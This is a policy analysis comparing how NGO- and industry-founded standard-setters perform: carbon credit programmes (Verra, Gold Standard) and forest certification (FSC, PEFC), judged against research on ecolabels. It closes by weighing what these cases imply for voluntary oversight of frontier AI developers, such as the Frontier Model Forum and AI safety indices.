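Only two rows bear directly on Verra and Gold Standard. In them, cookstoves, a project type Gold Standard helped to develop, come out worse than the forest protection projects that damaged Verra's reputation. The gap may not be real, because the forest studies did not check the developers' estimates of carbon per hectare. A separate study of 12 projects found those estimates to be 23 to 30 per cent above the values in the scientific literature. Swinfield's newer forest ratio is also 10.7, with an interval that includes the cookstove ratio of 9.2.

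A programme chooses which project types to accept, however, so a difference in types is partly a difference in standards. Gold Standard deserves some recognition for staying out of avoided deforestation, where the baseline is especially hard to verify. This does not show that NGOs are stricter founders, because Gold Standard was following the CDM, which had excluded forest protection in 2001, and large conservation NGOs helped to get it into Verra's standard. Verra also argues that leaving forests out deprived conservationists in poor countries of a possible source of money. Julia Jones, a co-author of the 2026 forest synthesis, warns in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'".

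### Verra's new forest method

Verra replaced its older forest methods with a new one, VM0048, in November 2023, about three years after West and colleagues published evidence of inflated baselines in the Brazilian Amazon. Verra said that most of the criticisms in a separate set of studies by Barbara Haya and others matched changes it had been working on for two years. Gold Standard's record on cookstoves is also mixed. It tightened its survey rules in 2017 and introduced metering in 2021, but kept accepting the high figures for non-renewable wood.

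Under VM0048, developers no longer pick their own reference area. The starting point is the average deforestation rate across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, over the previous five or six years. Outside data providers with no stake in the number of credits calculate it. According to Ostfeld, Haya's group judged this an improvement but thought the method still ignored logging that moves to other countries and underestimated the risk that forests would later be lost.

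The remaining dispute is over places where deforestation is already falling, because a baseline drawn from past years will be too high there. The Carbon Credit Quality Initiative, a rating project that WWF helped to found, expects VM0048 to over-credit for this reason. Verra replies in *On Today’s Release of New CCQI Scores for REDD Credits* that deforestation does not decline without investment, and that regular updates will lower the baseline wherever deforestation falls. It also says the method includes discounts for uncertainty.

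Brazil's history supports the critics. Between 2004 and 2012 government policy sharply reduced forest loss in the Amazon, so baselines drawn from earlier years probably made carbon projects there look better than they were. State investment reduced the deforestation, so the projects had no claim to the credits. Updating baselines helps only after the fact, and a jurisdiction that expects its deforestation to fall has the most to gain from joining now. Swinfield and colleagues would avoid the problem by issuing credits only after measuring what happened in comparison areas. Some methods for tree planting and improved forest management now do this.

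### The Integrity Council's decisions

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market tries to tell buyers which credits to trust. Its ten Core Carbon Principles cover areas such as additionality, permanence and independent auditing. A credit can carry the council's label only if the council has approved both the programme that issued it and the method used to generate it.

Verra and Gold Standard both passed the council's check on programmes in 2024, so its decisions on methods are more informative. In August 2024 the council refused its label to the existing renewable energy methods, which both programmes had used, because they did not test additionality strictly enough. That November it approved VM0048, but the approval did not cover the four older Verra methods that researchers had studied. It has since approved newer cookstove methods from both bodies. RMI, an American energy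 research group, cites Verra's VM0050 and Gold Standard's kitchen-test and metered methods in its account of recent progress on cookstoves. In September 2026 the trade press reported that the council had also approved Version 5 of Verra's standard.

These decisions fit the research fairly well, since the council found good and bad methods in both programmes. They are weaker evidence than the measurements, because the council assesses written rules, and Haya's group blamed the worst forest credits mainly on how developers and auditors applied the rules. Ostfeld also objects that people with a stake in the market, including large oil and gas companies, have heavily influenced the council. However, the council withheld its label from more than 200 million unused renewable energy credits, which suggests that it doesn't simply do what sellers want. Its approval of VM0048 is harder to judge, because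 the Carbon Credit Quality Initiative assessed the same method and expected it to over-credit. Neither body could yet compare many credits issued under the new rules with what happened to the forests.

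## Forest certification results: FSC and PEFC compared

The NGO-founded FSC and the industry-founded PEFC certify the same kind of land, so they can be compared more closely than carbon credit schemes can. Researchers have studied the two schemes' written rules much more thoroughly than the forests they certify.

### Three measures of a strict rule

Scholars have disagreed for years about whether competing schemes push each other's standards up or drag them down. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, traced much of the disagreement to researchers who measured different things and called them all strictness. They separate three measures:

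- Scope is the number of issues that the rules address at all.
- Prescriptiveness is the share of issues on which the rules impose specific, mandatory requirements.
- Policy settings are how demanding those requirements are, such as the largest clear-cut a scheme allows.

They used these measures to compare FSC's American standard with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) from 2008 to 2016 on 48 social and environmental issues listed in a report for the US Green Building Council. The American forest and paper industry's association founded SFI, now PEFC's largest member system, as a friendlier alternative to FSC.

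| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing forest for other uses | Prohibited, except in limited areas with lasting conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Owners normally map it as conservation forest and restore some where it would naturally occur | Owners support and take part in conservation programmes |
| Endangered species | Owners survey for them or assume they are present | Owners protect them at known sites |
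| Indigenous peoples | Owners need their free, prior and informed consent | Owners write a policy acknowledging a commitment to respect their rights |

Both schemes address most of these issues, but the details differ a lot, so checking only whether a topic appears makes them look more alike than they are. For example, SFI's rule on endangered species protects only known sites, so an owner can avoid the obligation by never looking for any. FSC's rule removes that advantage.

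Judge-Lord and his colleagues found that FSC and SFI were similar in scope, which hardly changed over the eight years. Both became more prescriptive, FSC more so, a pattern the researchers call upward divergence. If, for example, FSC went from mandatory requirements on 30 of the 48 issues to 36, while SFI went from 15 to 18, the gap would grow from 15 issues to 18. An industry claim that SFI had raised its standards and an environmental group's claim that it had fallen further behind FSC could then both be true.

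The requirements FSC added were also more likely to cost firms money, while many of SFI's additions may have benefited firms. This fits the record of Responsible Care, which reduced accidents but not routine pollution.

The comparison leaves out auditing and enforcement, and it ends in 2016. SFI updated its standards in January 2022. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, still rates FSC as superior on core environmental, social and supply-chain goals, though it calls FSC "far from perfect". The Sierra Club votes in FSC's environmental chamber, so it is not a neutral judge.

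### How competition changed both schemes

Overdevest and Zeitlin (2012), in *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime*, give a more favourable account of the industry schemes, building on Overdevest's earlier work, including a 2010 study of competition between forest standards. At first these schemes lacked independent audits, consultation with outsiders, regular revisions and a governing body that shared power with other interests. NGOs that supported FSC published detailed comparisons wherever a competitor appeared, hoping that retailers and governments would reject the weaker schemes.

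The industry schemes improved their rules because they needed retailers and government buyers to accept their labels. Those buyers feared that a supplier's weak certificate would damage their own reputations, so they began to ask whether the schemes were equivalent, which Overdevest and Zeitlin call "benchmarking for equivalence". The industry schemes then had to justify each difference or remove it. By 2011 a WWF study found that PEFC's revised international standard had come "much closer" to the ISEAL code.

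FSC also introduced simpler procedures for small forests and group certificates, because the same comparisons showed that PEFC was cheaper and easier for small owners. Whether this weakened FSC depends on what it gave up. For example, auditing a small wood less often may save money without causing harm if nobody fells trees there in most years.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Overdevest and Zeitlin mostly describe how schemes make and check their rules. An industry scheme can add outside auditors and public consultation without asking its members to cut less timber, so it can catch up with FSC on procedure while falling behind on what owners must do in the forest. Both teams reject the prediction that competition would lead to a race to the bottom in the written rules.

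Neither account proves that competition caused the improvement. For example, FSC and SFI both began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, and Judge-Lord and his colleagues could not tell whether one had reacted to the other or both had reacted to something else. Overdevest and Zeitlin also object to treating a stricter rule as automatically better. A wide no-logging strip beside streams may matter on a steep slope but achieve little on flat ground.

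The European Commission's *Promoting Closer-to-Nature Forestry in the EU through voluntary forest certification schemes* (2025), written by outside authors, compared FSC's and PEFC's national standards in eight countries with the EU's guidelines on managing forests in ways that imitate nature. The results varied about as much within each scheme as between the two. On the goal of letting natural processes work, FSC's standards in Germany, Poland and Romania matched the guidelines well, but its Slovak standard did not explicitly mention it. PEFC's Italian, Polish and Slovenian standards matched moderately well, and its French and Romanian ones had clear gaps.

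PEFC's standards put timber production ahead of ecology more often than FSC's. The Polish one made measures to diversify the forest depend on economic feasibility, and the Swedish one tied the regrowth of trees to profitable timber production. PEFC did better in Slovenia, where its standard required owners to leave 3 per cent of the wood in the forest as deadwood, which many insects and fungi need. Most standards under both schemes set no figure for deadwood.

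The study also included Ekoskog, a small Swedish scheme that matched the guidelines more closely than either FSC or PEFC. It limits harvesting to single trees or small groups, with no gap larger than 0.2 hectares, and bans pesticides and fertiliser. FSC is therefore stricter than PEFC on average, but not the strictest scheme available.

The European comparison has two weaknesses as a measure of strictness. A national standard may leave out a rule because the country's law already contains it, and the comparison did not cover those laws. Several standards have also changed since the assessment, including five of the eight PEFC standards.

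### Results in the forest

Managers of well-run forests are more likely to apply for a certificate because they have less to change. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified forests would therefore count good management that came before certification as a benefit of it. Most early studies did not account for this and found large benefits.

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, tried to remove this bias in Mexico. According to Blackman and colleagues' 2015 working paper, their sample covered 3,010 forest holdings, of which 64 had an FSC certificate at some point. Satellite images showed how much of each holding lost its trees in each year from 2001 to 2012. In simplified form, their model was:

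share cleared = holding's usual level + effect of the year + effect of certification + other factors + error

Each holding's usual level accounts for lasting differences between holdings, such as a skilled manager or a remote location. The year effect accounts for anything that affected every holding at once, such as timber prices. The study also matched each certified holding with up to four similar uncertified ones in the same region, and separately compared certified holdings only with themselves and each other. It looked for effects while a certificate was in force, during its first five years and in the two years before it was awarded.

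None of these tests detected an effect on deforestation, but a small benefit could have gone unnoticed because only 457 of the 18,103 yearly observations came from certified holdings. Certification's promoters in Mexico had also started with forests that were already well managed, which left little deforestation to prevent. An earlier study by Blackman's team fits this explanation, since most of the more than 1,000 corrections that auditors had demanded from 35 Mexican holdings concerned minor procedural matters.

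Zwerts and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, found much more positive results in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They placed camera traps in 14 logging concessions, half of them FSC-certified, and collected 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species. The cameras recorded more mammals in the certified concessions. The difference was greatest for species weighing more than 10 kilograms and for those most in need of protection, such as forest elephants and western lowland gorillas. Rodents and other small animals made up a larger share of the animals recorded in the uncertified concessions.

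The two results are compatible because the studies measured different harms. Loggers in Central Africa take scattered trees, so satellite images may show little forest loss, but the roads they build let hunters reach the animals. FSC-certified companies there close old roads, search vehicles for wild meat and provide workers with other food. These measures would not show up in a count of cleared hectares. The African study is also limited. It covered only 14 concessions, and nobody had photographed them before certification, so some of the certified ones may have started with more elephants.

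In *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, Heilmayr and Lambin (2016) examined three arrangements meant to stop companies replacing natural forest with plantations: FSC, CERTFOR (an industry-led scheme that PEFC endorses), and a moratorium agreed between companies and environmental groups. They matched properties, compared them before and after joining, and found that participation reduced deforestation by between 2 and 23 per cent. Collaborative arrangements did better than confrontational ones, which favours FSC's model of shared decisions.

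Graf (2024), in *The Forest Stewardship Council in Chile*, is more pessimistic. Between 2016 and 2022 he conducted 69 interviews, some of them repeat interviews, with people in companies, NGOs, the state and affected communities, including Indigenous Mapuche. He found that campaigns linking local activists with buyers in the United States and Europe had pushed the big forestry companies into certification in the late 2000s, and that this changed how the companies worked. He argues that the companies later expanded their influence over FSC in Chile and pushed critics out.

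Graf's evidence is more about capture than about the state of the forest. He found many of his expert interviewees through other people's recommendations, which can overrepresent people who know and agree with each other. His account supports the claim that firms acted to gain influence, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires evidence that this moved Chile's rules or audits away from FSC's purpose.

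The best-designed study of PEFC-certified forests that Blackman and his colleagues found comes from Sweden. Nordén and others used inspection records to test whether certified owners broke fewer of the laws that protect valuable habitats. Neither FSC nor PEFC certification reduced breaches. Obeying the law is only a minimum requirement of both schemes, and the study could not test whether owners met the additional rules.

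| Place | Scheme | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | FSC | Satellite images of certified and similar holdings | No detectable effect on deforestation |
| Gabon and Republic of Congo | FSC | Animals photographed in 14 logging concessions | More large mammals |
| Kalimantan, Indonesia | FSC | Satellite images over three periods | Less deforestation, but more gaps in the remaining forest |
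| Chile | FSC, a PEFC-endorsed scheme, a moratorium | Matched properties before and after joining | 2 to 23 per cent less deforestation |
| Sweden | FSC and PEFC | Official inspection records | No fewer breaches of habitat law |

Only the Chilean and Swedish studies test both schemes together, and each covers only one country. There is therefore little evidence that FSC's forests do better than PEFC's, although the evidence that FSC has stricter rules is fairly strong. Nearly all the favourable results compare FSC forests with uncertified ones. PEFC has certified more land than FSC for years, so the shortage of research on its effects is a serious gap. PEFC has the best access to the data needed to fill it.

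### Which NGOs left FSC and which stayed

FSC has lost several of its most prominent supporters, for different reasons:

- Friends of the Earth in England, Wales and Northern Ireland stopped recommending the label in 2008, after a series of controversial certificates.
- Fern, a European forest group, left in 2011 because it objected to FSC's involvement with carbon markets.
- Greenpeace International, a founding member, let its membership lapse in 2018. It no longer trusted FSC to protect forests consistently, especially where governments were weak.

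Only the complaints about certificates and protection cast doubt on FSC's credibility. Fern's was a dispute about policy.

WWF and the Sierra Club have stayed in FSC. In 2018 a Sierra Club complaint led to the suspension of a large American flooring importer's certificate, because the company had sold uncertified flooring as certified. The Sierra Club argues that FSC's member-based system also gives the club ways to improve the rules.

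PEFC has had no comparable wave of departures, mainly because the same groups never joined, so counting resignations would make it look misleadingly more credible than FSC. In 2013, Greenpeace and ForestEthics, another campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to act against SFI's environmental claims. Their complaint, quoted in *SFI “Greenwashing” Complaint Filed with Federal Trade Commission* (2013), called SFI a "timber industry-funded forest certification system" that misled consumers. More than 2,800 individuals also filed complaints. The complaints do not prove the accusations, but they show how little these groups trusted SFI twelve years after FSC's supporters began comparing the two.

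When Greenpeace left FSC, it did not move to PEFC and had no stricter worldwide scheme to join, so it gave up on certification as a guarantee. Apart from small newcomers such as Ekoskog, FSC's rivals are all less demanding, which is probably one reason FSC improves more slowly than its critics want.

### What a strict rival provides

FSC put pressure on the industry schemes in two ways. Critics could use its rules as a benchmark and point to specific clauses that PEFC or SFI lacked. Its certified forests also gave buyers an alternative, so a retailer that doubted SFI could refuse the SFI label and still stock certified paper. Without that alternative, the NGOs' reports would have threatened the industry far less.

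But a forest owner who finds FSC too strict can switch to PEFC and still have a label that many governments accept. This limits how far FSC can tighten its rules without losing forests, and it lets companies in its economic chamber credibly threaten to leave during votes such as those in Bali.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has no stricter rival of this kind. The nearest equivalents are independent indices that grade AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the best-known one. A panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, based on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the 2025 editions, a C+.

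| | FSC | AI safety index |
|---|---|---|
| How a company comes under review | It applies | The index grades it, with or without its consent |
| Evidence | Site visits, records, interviews | Public documents and questionnaire answers |
| Who sets the criteria | Members, voting in three chambers | The publisher and its advisers |
| Result | A certificate that buyers can demand | A grade |
| Response to a breach | Corrections, suspension, expulsion | A lower grade in the next edition |
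| Who pays | Mainly certified companies | Donors |

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has two advantages over FSC. AI companies cannot withdraw from it, whereas a timber company can leave FSC for PEFC, and the institute loses no fee when it gives a bad grade. The institute's campaigning is a reason to read its grades critically. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so companies can argue that it grades them harshly. FSC's supporters had similar motives when they compared forest schemes, but their reports were still useful because anyone could check them against the published rules.

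An index does not set a standard that a company can adopt and an auditor can check. Because graders mostly see documents, a company that wants a better grade may write a longer policy without changing how it tests a model. In Judge-Lord and colleagues' terms, this risks rewarding scope over prescriptiveness. An index also compares companies mainly with each other, so the best grade may go to a company with inadequate safeguards.

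Public comparison can change what AI companies disclose. Stanford researchers score developers out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after companies saw their first scores and supplied more information. It then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had revised the criteria and the group of companies in between, so part of the fall may be due to stricter criteria. A good score one year does not commit a company to anything the next, whereas an FSC certificate lasts five years and requires an audit every year.

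The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the kind of benchmark FSC provided. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission in 2025, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Critics can compare its safety and security chapter with a developer's own framework and ask why a particular measure is missing. But the code helps companies show they comply with EU law, and it has no label that buyers outside the EU could ask for.

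Forest campaigners also had the advantage of moving first. FSC was six years old when PEFC appeared, so the industry scheme faced comparison with a stricter standard from the start. In AI, the developers' forum came first, and SAFA could set the terms for auditors before anyone outside the industry writes a full standard to compare it with. An alliance of NGOs, academics and insurers could still write one, but companies would have little reason to care unless a large buyer, such as a government, insisted on it.

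## Which design features went with capture or credibility

Anyone who wrote a stricter standard for AI would have to decide how much of FSC's design to borrow. The case for borrowing it runs like this:

1. Standard-setters differ in design, meaning who founded them, who votes, who pays, and what happens to firms that break the rules.
2. The better-designed ones proved more credible.
3. Their design made them so, rather than something else about them.
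4. The same designs would do the same for frontier AI.

All four claims have to be true. Studies of many labels strongly support the claim that designs differ, but provide much weaker evidence for the other three.

### Three studies of many schemes

Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2017), in *The institutional design of ecolabels*, asked whether the type of organisation behind an environmental label predicts its rules. They combined a public directory of labels with their own survey and got complete answers for 189 labels based in OECD countries. They counted environmental NGOs and standard-setting organisations with no ties to industry as "independent" sponsors. Each label's managers answered yes-or-no questions about seven rules.

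| Rule | Independent (117) | Government (31) | Industry (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms must report specific data | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| The label assesses its environmental or social impacts | 70% | 71% | 46% |
| Firms must improve over time | 62% | 61% | 44% |
| Third-party audits | 64% | 68% | 49% |
| Third-party certification | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| Reports on how firms corrected failures | 80% | 65% | 68% |
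| Public audit or assessment reports | 38% | 36% | 24% |

Industry labels did worse than independent ones on six of the seven rules, and four of those gaps were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Industry labels did best on reporting data, which is a small burden for a firm if nobody assesses the data.

These differences between averages predict individual cases poorly. In a randomly chosen pair of one independent and one industry label, only the independent label would require third-party audits about a third of the time, only the industry label about a sixth of the time, and both or neither about half the time.

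The managers surveyed were describing their own rules, and those at industry labels replied less often. Darnall and colleagues suspect that labels with weak rules did not reply. If so, the true gap is wider. A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how demanding a rule is, and FSC and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative differed most in how demanding their rules were.

Van der Ven's *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance* (2015) used a more detailed measure. It scored 123 international labelling bodies, mostly from their public documents, on 38 recommendations that recur in published guidelines on running a label, such as ISEAL's and ISO's. A body that followed every relevant recommendation would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.97 (FSC), with an average of 0.54.

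He then tested what went with a high score, using a statistical model that in simplified form is:

log(score ÷ (1 − score)) = starting value + effect of founder + effect of reach + other effects

His estimates imply the following for a body that would otherwise have the average score of 0.54:

- If an existing environmental NGO had started it or provided most of its first funding, it would score about 0.69.
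- If buyers could find its label in 50 more countries, it would score about 0.67.
- If it were a non-profit instead of a business, it would score about 0.61.
- Start-up money from industry and competition from other labels would make no detectable difference.

Van der Ven's study and the one by Darnall and colleagues agree where they overlap, although their results on industry money seem to conflict. When van der Ven split his index into ten parts, industry-funded bodies did significantly worse on two: rigour, which includes thorough checks and competent auditors, and the use of experts in writing standards. They did no worse on consulting stakeholders or managing conflicts of interest. So an industry body may run an open process and still be lenient when it checks firms.

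FSC's first place is less impressive than it looks, because the index partly follows guidelines that FSC helped write through ISEAL. The index's ten parts mirror ISEAL's credibility principles. Van der Ven also says that two bodies with the same score could write standards that differ greatly in strictness.

Van der Ven later moved away from explanations based on sponsors, arguing in *Beyond Greenwash* (2019) that rigour and credibility depend more on how a body interacts with the firms it governs than on who owns or sponsors it. He also rejects the idea that small labels are better and encourages them to expand. On this view, a founder's identity matters less than whether firms need the label enough to accept its demands.

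The third study, MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), is much more pessimistic. It covers 40 international bodies in which companies and civil society set standards together, including FSC, PEFC and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. MSI Integrity, which grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic, spent a decade interviewing hundreds of people and read more than 1,500 pages of procedures. It examined whether these bodies protect the people whose rights are at stake, such as farm workers and communities near mines.

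- Among bodies that disclose who makes their main decisions, 98 per cent include both industry and civil society. Only 13 per cent include the affected people, who never hold a majority.
- Of the 18 bodies that can discipline members, 11 publish a list of those they have suspended or expelled.
- Of the 27 with a complaints procedure, seven disclose the outcomes of individual complaints.
- Of the 20 oldest, five had directly measured their effects on the affected people in the previous five years.

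MSI Integrity concluded that multi-stakeholder initiatives had failed as a way of protecting human rights, though it still thought them useful for dialogue and learning. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that hardly any of them can show that they protect anyone. The study also has no comparison group of bodies without civil society. If 98 per cent of the initiatives have mixed boards, mixed boards cannot explain why some do better than others.

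Bennett Freeman, who helped to create or govern four multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs), thought it premature to dismiss them. He argues in his reply, in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*, that they had limited aims and were meant to supplement governments, not replace them. Freeman is defending his own work, but he concedes that direct benefits are hard to demonstrate and lists a design flaw in each of the four. The Fair Labor Association, for example, has no trade unions on its board.

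None of the three studies tests whether better design makes a body more credible. Two examine what kind of founder goes with good rules, and the third looks for measured results and finds few. Evidence on whether good rules go with true certificates or accurate credits has to come from individual bodies whose claims someone has checked.

### The bodies side by side

| | FSC | PEFC | Gold Standard | Verra | FMF |
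|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | NGOs and some timber traders | Forest owners | NGOs | A climate non-profit and business groups | AI developers |
| Can civil society block a change? | Yes | Unlikely | Yes, on the board, if it decides by majority | No | No |
| Main income | Fees from certified firms | Payments from national systems | Fees or a share of credits, per credit issued | Fees per credit claimed | Members' dues |
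| Heaviest penalty | Ends ties with a whole corporate group | Ends endorsement of a country's system | Refuses or cancels credits | Cancels credits, demands replacements | Perhaps expulsion |
| Evidence on capture | Contested: conversion vote, company influence in Chile | No documented shift, but lenient from the start | No documented case | Approved a method that a director's company helped to develop | No binding rules that could shift |
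| Evidence on credibility | Stricter rules, mixed results in forests | Weaker rules on average, few measured results | Severe over-crediting on cookstoves | Severe over-crediting on forest protection | Makes no claims to test |

A fair test would compare two bodies that do the same job and differ in only one feature, but no such pair exists. FSC and Gold Standard are alike in their founders, civil society's power and their ability to punish, and differ mainly in what they charge for. But FSC certifies forests and Gold Standard issues carbon credits, so there is no common measure of their results. PEFC and the FMF were both founded by industry and are funded by their members, and neither gives civil society a veto. They differ mainly in that PEFC's auditors can withdraw a certificate, while the FMF has no auditors and certifies nothing, so it has no results to compare with PEFC's.

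Each pair in the same industry differs in at least two of the four features, and FSC and PEFC differ in all four. Gold Standard and Verra charge in similar ways and have similar penalties, but they differ in who founded them and how much power civil society has. Those two features tend to go together because founders write the voting rules.

A change within one body can isolate a feature's effect better than a comparison between two bodies. PEFC opened its membership after its 2008 governance review, and by 2011 WWF found PEFC's standard much closer to ISEAL's code. But buyers were also pressing PEFC to improve in those years, so the new members may not have caused the change. Verra's 2025 fee change altered only one incentive, but Verra has not published the figures that would show the effect.

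The features do not have equal support:

- Founders went with stricter written rules, in forests and across the 189 labels. They did not go with accurate carbon credits.
- A civil society veto protected strict rules at FSC, but the companies' matching veto stopped the members from making the rules stricter.
- Payment has its clearest effect on auditors, who reported less pollution when the polluter paid them. The evidence that a standard-setter's own fees bend its decisions is mostly circumstantial.
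- Penalties seem to matter, judging by the slow progress of Responsible Care's members when the programme had none. But FSC and Verra usually acted only after outsiders had exposed a breach.

Having NGO founders also does not guarantee that a body will keep its original character. The Science Based Targets initiative, which has checked the climate targets of more than 8,000 companies, began as a collaboration between the United Nations and NGOs. In April 2024 its board announced that companies could use carbon credits against emissions in their supply chains. Ostfeld relays a Bloomberg report that staff at first took the statement for the work of hackers and removed it. Employees then warned publicly that the announcement had bypassed the organisation's procedures, and its leaders said no rule had changed yet. Staff who were willing to object held the board back, and their willingness could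 not have been predicted from the four features.

### Could something other than design explain the record?

Verra's early steering committee is the best evidence against a simple link between balanced voting and credible results. Verra's board kept the committee's two-thirds rule, but Verra later approved the methods behind its worst forest credits.

The committee may not be a fair test of balanced voting, since commercial sectors together could probably outvote the NGOs. But a veto for the NGOs would not have kept forest credits out, because large conservation groups wanted them in. The errors were also mostly in technical choices about baselines and reference areas, which developers and auditors made project by project, outside the committee.

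The type of project is therefore a strong rival explanation for the carbon results. Cookstove and avoided-deforestation projects both require an estimate of what would have happened without them. Researchers found roughly ninefold over-crediting for cookstoves and tenfold for avoided deforestation, in programmes with different kinds of founders. A method that metered each household's fuel was far more accurate than surveys run under the same programme. The difficulty of measurement seems to have affected accuracy more than board membership did.

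A body's industry explains its procedures less well. Van der Ven's scores for seven bodies that label forest products ranged from 0.24 to 0.97, almost the full spread of his sample. Scores for the four in carbon offsets ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. Something other than industry must explain these gaps, and design is a reasonable candidate.

Size went with credibility in some cases but not others. Reach had the largest standardised effect in van der Ven's model, perhaps because big labels can afford better procedures, or because good procedures attract buyers. But Verra is by far the largest carbon programme, with 64 per cent of credits retired in 2024, and its size did not make its forest credits accurate. A large programme also has more bad projects to find, even if its error rate is average.

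A body's age is a weaker explanation. After van der Ven controlled for the other variables, newer labels scored very slightly better, but the result was only marginally significant and did not appear in most of his simpler models. Age matters more for judging enforcement. FSC's list of companies it has cut off starts in 2007, fourteen years after its founding. The FMF was founded in 2023, so the lack of any public sanction so far is weak evidence that it will never impose one.

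Outside scrutiny is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss, since it affects what anyone knows about the other bodies. Verra ranks above some of the other main carbon programmes for transparency, according to analyses that Ostfeld cites. Researchers can recalculate credits only where a programme publishes enough data, so an open programme may look worse than a secretive one with the same faults.

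Scrutiny also changes behaviour. Verra gave the South Cardamom forest project in Cambodia an extra label for benefits to local communities. Project activities began in January 2015, but the first audit recorded no consultation with the communities until August 2017. In the second audit, several communities reported that many residents had never heard of the project. According to Ostfeld, Verra took no corrective action until Human Rights Watch shared its preliminary findings in May 2023. One auditor told the group that the timing of the consultation had been outside the scope of its audit.

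The known failures of any of these bodies depend partly on how closely people watched it. FSC has had campaigners inside and outside it since 1993, while PEFC's forests have been studied far less. Some of FSC's apparent failures are on record because someone documented them. The existing evidence cannot separate the effect of FSC's chambers from the effect of this scrutiny, and the two are connected because NGOs with votes can also see what FSC is doing.

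### How far the comparison holds for AI

Supporters of the analogy can point out that forest owners and AI developers both know more about their own conduct than outsiders do, and both gain if outsiders think well of that conduct. In both industries, whoever pays the auditor has influence over the auditor. Most of the features in the table are ways of limiting that influence, and they aren't specific to forestry.

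Shared control is also possible in technology. The Global Network Initiative, the only technology body among MSI Integrity's 40, brings companies together with NGOs, investors and academics to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship. Google and Microsoft, two of the FMF's four founders, helped start it in 2008. Freeman, who also co-founded the initiative, told readers of the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic that companies must show their efforts to the other members, who decide whether they have complied. His main criticism, which should interest the FMF, is that the public thinks the initiative protects online privacy in general, when it assesses only how companies respond to governments.

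Opponents can point out that none of the 40 bodies on MSI Integrity's list is specific to health care or finance, where failures can ruin or kill people and governments license firms. Private standard-setters in forestry and farming grew up where governments could not agree on cross-border rules. Hassabis chose the stockbrokers' regulator, which is backed by law, as his model for AI. If AI is more like medicine than timber, the record of FSC or Verra is little help in judging whether a voluntary body is the right tool.

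A closer look at five differences gives a mixed picture.

The FMF's small membership makes expulsion harder but close inspection easier. FSC and its auditors deal with about 70,000 certificates, while the FMF has six members. FSC could end ties with nine corporate groups and carry on, but the FMF would lose a sixth of its members by expelling one. However, six developers could easily each have a permanent team of evaluators, as Amodei proposed, whereas nobody could station an inspector in every certified sawmill. INPO's inspections of American nuclear plants show that close inspection of a small industry can work, though INPO had a government regulator behind it.

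AI industry bodies have no label that buyers look for. The FSC has power because retailers want its logo, and in van der Ven's study, standard-setters with wider reach tended to have good procedures. A government could create similar demand in AI by buying only from developers that pass an outside audit, and insurers could do the same through their premiums. Until someone does, a developer that leaves an industry body loses very little business.

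**Secret evidence.** Anyone with satellite images can check a forest without the owner's permission. Outsiders can test a released AI model, but they cannot see one that a company is still training, and in 2026 the worst incidents happened during internal tests. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a weakness can help attackers exploit it. But secrecy can also make it hard for outsiders to keep working with companies in a shared body. In 2013 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left the Global Network Initiative because government secrecy about surveillance stopped the member companies from speaking freely about their own systems. Forest and carbon bodies are not very open either, since only 34 per cent of the labels in Darnall and colleagues' sample published audit or assessment reports.

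AI changes too fast for a new threshold to wait the three years between FSC assemblies. This is a good reason not to copy how FSC writes technical rules, but it has no bearing on who should pay auditors, who may complain, or who may see the evidence, because those arrangements do not go out of date when a new model appears. MSI Integrity found that reforms in mixed bodies were usually slow and took a lot of civil society's resources, so an AI body that shared control would need a quicker way to settle disputes than FSC has.

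**Harm to outsiders.** The person who buys a certified table does not live in the forest, so a bad certificate mostly hurts other people, as a dangerous AI system might. Both industries also leave out the people who bear the risk. They differ in how much harm a single breach can do. A body that punishes firms afterwards can work if breaches are small and frequent, because the penalty for one deters the next. If one breach could kill thousands of people, someone has to be able to stop it beforehand, and neither FSC nor Verra has ever needed that power over its members.

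Worker-driven schemes, which are not in the table, deal with part of this problem. In these schemes, which MSI Integrity contrasts with the bodies it studied, the workers at risk help design the rules, and companies sign contracts that make the rules legally enforceable. An AI developer could sign a similar contract allowing an independent evaluator to halt a training run after a failed test, and a court could enforce the halt if the developer refused. The contract would not depend on a label or on rival companies voting to punish each other, but the developer would have to agree to it voluntarily and in advance.
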